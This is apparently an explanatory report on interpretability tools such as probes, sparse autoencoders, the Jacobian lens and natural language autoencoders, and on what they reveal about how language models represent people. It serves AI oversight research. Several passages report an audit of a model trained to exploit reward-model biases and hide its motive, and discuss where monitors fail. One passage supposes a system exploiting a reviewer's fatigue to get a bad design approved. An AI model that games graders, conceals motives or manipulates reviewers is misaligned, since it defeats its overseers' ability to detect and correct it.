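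So the researcher has to name the concept beforehand, and her examples determine what the probe detects. If every hurried examiner in the training set has a train to catch, 0.93 may only mean that the prompt mentions a train. She can check this by testing the probe on examiners who are hurried for other reasons and on patient examiners in prompts that mention trains. Even a probe that passes shows only that the concept is present in the network, as the deletion experiments showed.

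Probes also go out of date as a model is trained further. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to a model and then continued training it. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed close to chance. A simple linear correction between the old and new activations restored them in all nine cases, so the information was still there. An overseer who used an old probe on a later version of a model might therefore get a low reading even if the model represented the examiner as clearly as before.

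### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to choose the concept in advance. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a fixed pattern of numbers that can enter the sum in a larger or smaller amount. The encoder works out the amounts,

f = max(0, W_enc a + b_enc),

and the decoder adds the features up:

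â = W_dec f + b_dec.

If a has 4,000 numbers, f might have 60,000, nearly all of them zero. Researchers train both parts on activations from a great deal of ordinary text, to minimise

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much one counts against the other. (Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder pattern, since otherwise the network could cheat by shrinking f and enlarging the patterns.)

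Suppose the autoencoder can rebuild a from a few features with total strength 8 and an error of 0.10, or from many features with total strength 20 and an error of 0.04. At λ = 0.01 the losses are 0.18 and 0.24, so training favours using few features. At λ = 0.001 they are 0.108 and 0.060, so training favours using many. What counts as a feature therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

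For the ramp question, the result is a list with entries such as "feature 20,417, strength 6.1". A person or, often, another language model then has to label feature 20,417 by looking at the texts that activate it most. If these are about missed deadlines and short tempers, "impatience" is a reasonable guess. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) describes reliable labelling as an unsolved problem and interprets each feature using both the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, including its effects through later parts of the network. That would help here, because a feature that responds to hurried people and also promotes curt wording would interest the overseer more than one that only responds to hurried people.

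*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that differ when training starts from different random numbers. Concepts can also split across several features. In a related failure called absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. For example, the feature for impatient people might stay at zero for our examiner because a feature for exam marking has absorbed the case, so an overseer learns very little from finding no active feature for impatience. The method also assumes that activations are sums of such features, an assumption that researchers dispute.

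An active feature shows that the network is representing something, but some active features influence the output much more than others. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. To find out whether the model uses a particular feature on a particular prompt, researchers still have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

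### Causal interventions and circuit graphs

The usual intervention needs a second prompt, identical except that the examiner has one script left and a free afternoon. The overseer runs the model on this version and saves the activations. She then runs the original prompt again, overwrites a with its counterpart from the second run, and lets the remaining layers finish. Let m be the probability that the answer is a bare number with no working. The share of the difference that passes through this one activation is

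effect = (m_patched − m_hurried) / (m_patient − m_hurried).

If m is 0.8 for the hurried examiner, 0.2 for the patient one and 0.5 after the overwrite, the effect is (0.5 − 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.5.

Overwriting the whole list changes everything that differs between the prompts, including the trains. To test something narrower, she can add or remove only the direction that a probe or a feature picked out. Either way, she needs a hypothesis before she starts. The resulting change in behaviour is the most direct evidence any of these tools provides that the network uses the information.

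Editing activations can still mislead a researcher. If the model keeps several copies of the information, changing one may do nothing, as Cheng and Zhang found. A large edit can also push the network into a state that no real prompt would produce. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to make Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rhyme a couplet with "mouse" instead of the "rabbit" it had planned. Adding a direction to one activation worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). Overwriting the activation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed intervention may therefore just mean that the researcher edited the wrong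 layer.

Testing thousands of features one at a time is slow, so researchers also estimate many effects at once and draw them as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the output. The weight of an arrow is roughly the strength of the source feature multiplied by how much a small increase in it would raise the target, per unit of increase. If a time-pressure feature has strength 5 and each unit raises a brief-answer feature by 0.2, the arrow between them has weight 1. Researchers delete the weak arrows and read the paths that remain. For the ramp question, they would hope to find a path from "5 metres" through energy features to 9.9. If there were another path from "train to catch" to a shorter answer, they could see whether it connected to the physics features.

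Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to study a question much like ours. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was reading the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand.

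Researchers can build a graph without naming the intermediate concepts in advance, but they must choose which output to explain and then label the features. Each graph covers a single prompt and omits anything missing from the feature dictionary. The arrows are estimates based on small changes, so careful researchers confirm the important ones by intervening on the network.

### The Jacobian lens

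In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a less compute-intensive way to turn an activation into readable words. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later.

If you nudge the activation h at layer ℓ and token t, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's numbers at that token and every later one. For a small nudge, a table of rates called a Jacobian matrix describes the relationship: each entry gives how much one number at the end changes per unit change in one number here. The rates differ from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged them over token positions and a thousand prompts:

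J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

To read our activation, they would multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result, and apply W, the matrix with which the model itself turns final-layer numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

lens(a) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ a)).

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the output is a list of words ranked by probability. For the ramp question, the list might include "energy", "speed" and, if the model has drawn the inference, "impatient". An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the activation. It works well in the last few layers but less well in earlier ones, where the network arranges its information differently.

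The researcher does not have to name a concept beforehand, and the lens can reveal intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout from Anthropic's models included "spider". When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers.

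Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the lens, so researchers can also use the lens to change an activation. When they swapped the amount lying along "spider" with the amount lying along "ant" and left the rest alone, the model answered 6 legs instead of 8. Over 50 two-step questions of this kind, with the replacement chosen at random, the swap made the matching new answer the model's top answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model first identifies the spider and then uses that to find the number of legs, rather than that the "spider" direction simply contains a little of "8".

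A harder test used the same swap on sixteen kinds of question, such as those about a country's capital, language or continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked well for country names but badly for number words, which is a drawback for studying physics problems. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

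A word's appearance in the readout is, by itself, weak evidence that the model is using it. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whatever they asked the model to do with the passage. They then swapped Spanish for French inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

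The model can also use information that the readout doesn't show. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but numbers appeared in the readout only when someone asked it for the count. Similarly, a model with plenty of practice writing short answers for busy people might shorten this one without anything about impatience appearing in the readout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore does not claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough to catch a misaligned model.

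The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and it returns words without showing how they relate. If it lists "examiner", "student" and "impatient", we can't tell who is impatient. Some readouts make no sense, particularly in the first third of the layers.

Some of that early noise comes from the tool. *R-lens* describes a version that calculates the rates slightly differently, so fewer errors build up on the way back through the layers. At the word "Verona", this version ranked "Italy" first by about the fifth layer, where the original lens ranked it below 1,000th. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that most of the positions included in the average add noise, and that keeping only the 10 to 20 per cent with the largest effects made the lens significantly better.

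Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined these ideas that October in what they call the J++ lens. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, calculate a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine them with learned weights:

J++ = α₁J₁ + α₂J₂ + … + αₙJₙ.

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out spurious words. It is still one matrix per layer and takes as little compute to apply as the original. In its developers' tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, though they describe the work as preliminary.

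Outsiders have had mixed results with the lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, reports that the reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The review rates the lens as comparable to sparse autoencoders, clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. A commenter on the review had tested whether the lens could detect when a model silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-counting method scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

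*J-Lens*, a replication on GPT-2, had worse results. The older logit lens outperformed the new lens at all 11 layers of the small version and 22 of 23 in the medium one. GPT-2 is a 2019 model and tiny by current standards, while Anthropic had studied large production models and left open whether small ones have the same structure. The failure probably has more to do with small models than with the lens, but the lens's success on Claude doesn't guarantee that it will work on another network.

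### Natural language autoencoders

No list of single words can express "the examiner will stop reading at the first number". A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, returns whole sentences. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser takes an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original numbers. Training minimises the average error

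L = average of ‖a − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the match.

Left to themselves, the copies produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training them on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a model reading the text would be thinking about. They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained,

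FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖a − ā‖²),

where ā is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries brought the pair to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning to between 0.6 and 0.8.

For the ramp question, the overseer might get a few short paragraphs that mention an exam-style mechanics problem, a marker under time pressure and a brief numerical answer to come. She did not have to name any of these beforehand. But the verbaliser also produces false details. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. A reader can check a quotation against the prompt, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Among the claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check, those about broad themes were more accurate than specific ones, and those that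 recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. So the overseer should take "time pressure" seriously if it appears at ten tokens in a row, and ignore a claim that the train leaves at six if it appears only once.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace inaccurate descriptions to the training objective. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation but be wrong about what the activation does, and the reconstruction score does not penalise the error.

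Dingeto tested a released autoencoder for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by altering one claim at a time in its descriptions and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference when altered. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Even so, the score seems to depend mostly on the gist of a description.

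Dingeto also found private codes in all five runs on small artificial models whose contents were known exactly. The wording in these codes was false, but the reconstructor had learned to rely on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the Claude versions by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The scores barely fell, which is evidence against hidden codes but doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

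The most demanding test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The model read documents about a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 such biases, then learned to act on 47 of them and conceal why. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. An AI investigator had to find the motive behind this behaviour. According to the paper, investigators with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing any training data. Those without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same sort of generic text did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of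 a biased grader.

This is about the closest published test to our examiner, because the hidden motive was to please a grader. The improvement is large, but the investigators still failed at least 85% of the time. Success also depended on which layer the activations came from. Descriptions of activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never the reward model.

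Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the verbaliser more accurate by giving it activations from many layers and earlier tokens, and by rewarding verifiably true claims near the end of training. When they applied that reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training could lower some auditing scores even as reconstruction kept improving, presumably because details that matter to an auditor contribute little to rebuilding the activation.

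One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes close to measuring whether a model uses a piece of information. They showed an eight-billion-parameter model 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the right option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last one wrong, a judge had to tell from the tool's description whether the square was responsible. None of their improvements to the tool raised the score on this task. They suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-reading tools, including this one, were no better than the plain transcript for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An overseer who wants to know whether the examiner affected the answer would do better to delete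 the examiner from the prompt and run the model again.

Descriptions of a model's activations can help researchers intervene on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They took the description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activations produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

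All this takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors, and each reading requires generating about 500 tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe or a lens needs only a little multiplication per activation, so an overseer could run one all the time and generate descriptions only for passages that look suspicious.

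### Does the model treat the examiner as an agent?

The overseer can apply the umbrella test to the ramp question by varying what the examiner knows. Suppose the overseer adds to the prompt that the marking sheet misprints the answer as 99 and that the examiner has not noticed. A model that treats the examiner as an agent should predict that 9.9 will be marked wrong. If the overseer instead writes that the examiner has spotted the misprint, the model should predict that 9.9 will be marked right, even though the sheet is the same.

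She could train a probe to detect the examiner's belief, or look for it in a description, and then change the model's representation of that belief to see whether the predicted mark changes too. The table shows how each tool can help test this claim and the two simpler ones.

| Tool | Present | Used | Treated as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, for a concept named in advance | No | Can find a belief, if the examples separate belief from fact |
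| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, if the dictionary has a feature for it | Only if changing the feature changes the output | Can find a belief, if it has a feature of its own |
| Causal intervention | Only through its effects | Yes, for the change tested | Yes, if changed beliefs and goals alter the prediction as they should |
| Circuit graph | Yes, for features in the dictionary | An estimate, for one prompt | Can suggest how belief and goal combine |
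| Jacobian lens | Yes, if a single token names it | Only with a swap | No, because it lists words without their relations |
| Natural language autoencoder | Suggests it, with invented details | Only with an edit and a rerun | Can describe a belief, which then needs testing |

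## What have the tools found about people inside language models?

Psychologists use a short story to test whether a child has theory of mind, the ability to track other people's beliefs. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Large language models now pass simple versions of this test, and researchers have used interpretability tools to find out how. They have also looked for what a chatbot infers about its user.

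### Reading a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They used stories from BigToM, a collection of short belief tests. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained some probes to predict whether the statement was true, and others to predict whether the story's main character would believe it.

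The probes read attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate.

That 80 per cent is better evidence than it looks. Noor accepts the statement if it names the milk now in the pitcher and she saw the swap, or if neither is true. A linear probe cannot combine two separate facts in that way, as the pedestrian's scrambled intention showed, so the model must have done at least some of the combining itself.

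To test whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of the best heads along the direction for "Noor believes it, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 per cent on false-belief stories but fell from 95 to 85 per cent on true-belief stories. It got both versions of a story right 58 per cent of the time, up from 31. Shifting the activations along random directions made almost no difference.

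The result was less encouraging for a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Its accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of cases where it got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. The edit seems mainly to have changed which answer DeepSeek tended to give, without making it better at telling the two versions apart.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the method to models that take video. It reports that many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video also carry a linear signal of what the main character believes.

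### How a model looks up what a character knows

A probe can locate a belief without showing the steps the model took to reach it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out many of those steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. They wrote their own stories for the test. In a typical one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer in a busy restaurant, and then his coworker Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

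As the model processes the story, it labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer each come first in their category, and Carla, the cup and coffee come second. The model then copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", so the activations there hold those two labels and the drink's own. It likewise copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer".

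When the question about Carla arrives, the model copies her label and the cup's label to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads there compare them with the records. A head computes one list of numbers, the query q, from the last token and another, the key k, from each earlier token. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share of its information that the head takes from token i is

share_i = e^(q·k_i) / Σ_j e^(q·k_j).

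Suppose the match with the record at "coffee" scores 6, the match with the record at "beer" scores 2, and the other tokens contribute almost nothing. The head then takes 98 per cent of its information from "coffee", but at this stage it fetches only the label "second drink". Some layers later, the model uses that label in a second search, which fetches the word "coffee" itself. Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback.

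Their best evidence comes from copying activations from one story to another. In a second story, Carla acts first and pours tea, so the right answer is "tea" and its label is "first drink". Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of this story into a run on the original one. When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because those activations already contained the word itself. When they copied them from between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, but it is the first drink in the original, so the model should answer "beer" if it uses the copied label to look up the drink there. Memorised answers alone would not explain this result.

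Similar swaps located the earlier steps. The labels for characters and objects are found on the character and object tokens in layers 20 to 34, and the records form on the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38.

Other stories state what each character can see. If the text says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know about the coffee. The model creates a label for that sentence and refers back to it when processing the tokens of the question and answer. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which Bob could not observe Carla and replaced the activations for the sentence saying so with those from a story in which he could. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen.

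The overwrite worked on the sentence itself in layers 10 to 23, and on the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those layers, overwriting either one alone had no effect but overwriting both did, as you would expect if the model had to match information in one to information in the other. The lookback seems to fetch Carla's label, which would let the model use Carla's record to answer a question about Bob. Prakash and colleagues could not be sure of this because each story had only two characters.

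Strictly speaking, Bob has no belief about the cup, rather than a false one. But Prakash and colleagues report that the model uses the same mechanism on BigToM, where characters like Noor do have false beliefs. On this account, the model has a record connecting Noor with the oat milk, and nothing in the story connects her with the coworker's swap, so the model answers from that record. Prakash and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

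*Mechanist* (2026) reports something similar in the smaller Pythia models, with distinct heads for what it calls personal belief and attributed belief. Masking the heads confirmed that the models used them. The heads formed during training at about the same time as the corresponding abilities.

### Could the models be using shallow cues?

Stories like Sally's are common in training text. A model might learn that when a character leaves the room, the right answer is the first place mentioned. Critics compare such a model to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner for signs of when to stop tapping. (Hans was, admittedly, reading people rather well.)

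Melanie Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters come and go, talk to one another and move things around, then searched for the hardest ones. GPT-4o answered questions about these correctly 9 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B never did. Adults sometimes fail altered versions of the tests too, so failure alone does not prove that a model lacks the ability to reason about people. But Prakash and colleagues used only stories that their models answered correctly, so the mechanism they found explains those successes and may have little to do with what happens in a harder story.

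Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested whether models rely on memorised stories. They worked mostly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the analysis on Gemma-2-27B. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In a matching story, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it.

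A third version is a short Python program. If the program sets b = a.copy() and then changes a, b keeps the old value, as Alice's belief does. If it sets b = a, both names refer to the same list, so b changes too.

Sahin and colleagues overwrote the output of each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads, one at a time. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or variable was out of date. Another group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. Across all the heads, the effects for out-of-date beliefs and out-of-date variables correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.76 for beliefs and photographs.

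They then took the average difference between up-to-date and out-of-date cases in one task and added it to 22 of these heads while the model did the same task or a different one. On belief stories, they measured how much this raised the model's score for the alternative answer relative to the correct one, beyond the effect of a random change of the same size. The increase was 20.9 points using the difference from belief stories, 23.2 using the one from photographs and 15.6 using the one from Python. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The difference from belief stories had 68 per cent as much effect on photographs as the difference taken from photographs themselves, and 36 per cent as much effect on code as the one taken from code.

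Memorized stories about marbles and boxes cannot explain why Python helps, so the cruder versions of the shallow-cue objection look wrong for these models and tasks. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that a very abstract template could still explain the results, because all their prompts have the same simple structure. They did not test the heads on stories like Sclar's.

The Python result also makes it harder to describe the heads as a model of minds. They seem to detect when something that used to match the world no longer does. In people, brain imaging has found a region that responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no equivalent in Qwen, though they do not rule one out. They also didn't test whether the same heads help with intentions or desires, so their results don't establish whether the model treats Alice as an agent in the sense of the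 umbrella test.

This matters less to an overseer than to a psychologist, because Garrabrant's rule has to cover any use of information about people, with or without a concept of belief. The more practical problem is that the shared machinery can cause false alarms. An overseer who treated activity in these heads as a sign of reasoning about people would wrongly flag a model that was debugging a Python script.

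### What a chatbot infers about its user

In 2023 Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box* that ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. Viégas and Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the model had some internal record of her gender.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a representation of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose activations they could read. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations at the last token.

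The researchers trained a second set of probes for steering, on the last token of the user's message. They asked the model 30 questions per user attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the model answer each question twice, once with its activations pushed towards one kind of user and once towards the opposite kind, and asked GPT-4 to identify which answer was meant for which user.

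| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Answers matched to the right user after steering | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Some of the effects were unpleasant. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

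TalkTuner is a dashboard that uses probes to show users the model's guesses about them and lets them change those guesses. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). One man complained that the model kept recommending dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The probe had apparently detected the model's mistaken guess, which is what an overseer would want to know about.

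The accuracy of the reading probes is much weaker evidence than the table suggests. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until you know how well a simple reader could do from the text alone. Garg calls that the floor and measures how much of the remaining room the probe covers:

(probe's score − floor) / (best possible score − floor).

Garg trained a classifier on the TalkTuner conversations using only short runs of words or characters, without access to the model. It scored 92 to 98 per cent, and every reading probe's score fell within its margin of error. The imaginary users had followed instructions to make their attributes show. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out a user model, which seems right.

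Garg's objection does not apply to the steering results, because a word counter can't make a chatbot withhold direct flights. But pushing activations in a "female" direction might only make dresses a more likely topic, without changing anything the model has stored about the user.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) partly answer both objections in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They trained probes on four open models, using 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class outright. Each prompt also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that a probe had to learn whose attribute was whose. They then tested the probes on users who gave only a name or a job. A word counter trained on statements like "I'm a woman" would not have learned what the name Emily suggests about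 gender.

The probes still separated typically male from typically female first names in Magistral 24B, with an AUC of 0.989. In Qwen3 14B, the gender reading for each occupation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the actual share of women in that occupation. Steering along the race direction also changed the models' guesses about users, moving the predicted birthplace of a user's parents from Nigeria towards France.

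The reading may reflect the word "nurse" rather than the user, because the word is associated with women in ordinary text no matter who says it. A useful test would be whether the reading stays the same when the user mentions a sister who is a nurse.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested the behaviour of GPT-5, whose activations they could not read. It declined over 98 per cent of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when choosing between two jobs, it recommended the stereotypically male one 83 per cent of the time if its stored notes about the user mentioned a sport associated with men, and 63 per cent of the time if they mentioned a sport associated with women. Someone who read only its replies to the direct requests would conclude that it ignored gender.

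Later work covers more attributes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses the activations of three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, into a "user vector". Probes could recover 13 attributes from this vector almost as well as from the full activations. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a trained assistant that reduces activations to a short list of concepts and answers questions about them, including questions about the user.

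### Emotions, and a user who wasn't Russian

There is also evidence from a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Anthropic's summary of the same name (2026) describes directions that become active when a character in a text displays the matching emotion. These directions also track the model's own reaction as a user describes an increasingly dangerous situation. They affect behaviour too, since steering with the directions for positive emotions changes which options the model prefers. However, an overseer can't tell from an active direction whose emotion it represents.

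In all these studies the researchers knew what they were looking for. Natural language autoencoders can mention things that nobody asked about, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions bring up a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. (A language model that read the conversation would probably do as well, as they point out.)

In their most convincing example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker before that point, and well before it wrote any Russian. Replacing the vodka with champagne made no difference. Across five conversations that ended in five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other foreign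 language. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the replies.

Even in this case, the Russian reply told the researchers which conversation to examine and roughly what to look for. Researchers can now find particular representations of people in language models, and often confirm that the models use them, if they have a lead like that or a concept they can name and illustrate. Chen and colleagues chose age, gender, education and status because these matter in decisions such as hiring and lending. A system trying to get a bad design past a reviewer would benefit more from knowing how tired she was or which pages she tended to skim, which a probe for age would not detect.

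## What is inside models trained without human data?

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, is about as close as anyone has come to a capable system with no model of humans. Other networks were trained only on simulated fluids, planetary orbits or protein sequences. If interpretability tools can read such networks, an overseer can learn what reasoning that doesn't involve people looks like inside a network. Whether such systems can do enough to matter is a separate dispute, and the evidence on it has changed since 2021.

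### Human chess concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network estimates the likely result and how promising each move is, and the search program uses these estimates to explore continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside the network for concepts that human players use.

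The researchers treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. Many of the rules came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had written formulas for things like king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 for features such as forks and pins. They applied the rules to positions from 100,000 recorded human games and trained linear probes to predict the resulting numbers from AlphaZero's activations, at every layer and at many stages of its training. For comparison, they trained some probes on the raw board and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

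After 64,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, a probe halfway through the network's twenty main layers could account for over 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, up from very little early in training. Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000, and a second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, especially those about pawns, stayed hard to read throughout. This may be because each probe could use only a small share of the activations, while pawns occupy many squares.

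Among the probe's worst errors were 12 positions where it predicted a much higher score for White than Stockfish gave. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will handle it, but AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little by itself. So part of the 25 per cent that the probe missed came from a real difference between the two programs.

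An overseer could easily mistake these results for evidence that AlphaZero models humans. Its activations predict how a human-designed program would score a position, so they presumably also predict, to some extent, what a chess teacher would say about it. This gives them mutual information with human judgement, but only because AlphaZero and the teacher both know chess. Hobson's amendment deals with this case, since the activations should reveal nothing more about the teacher once the facts about the position are known. But a tool that treated human concepts as a sign of a model of humans would wrongly flag AlphaZero.

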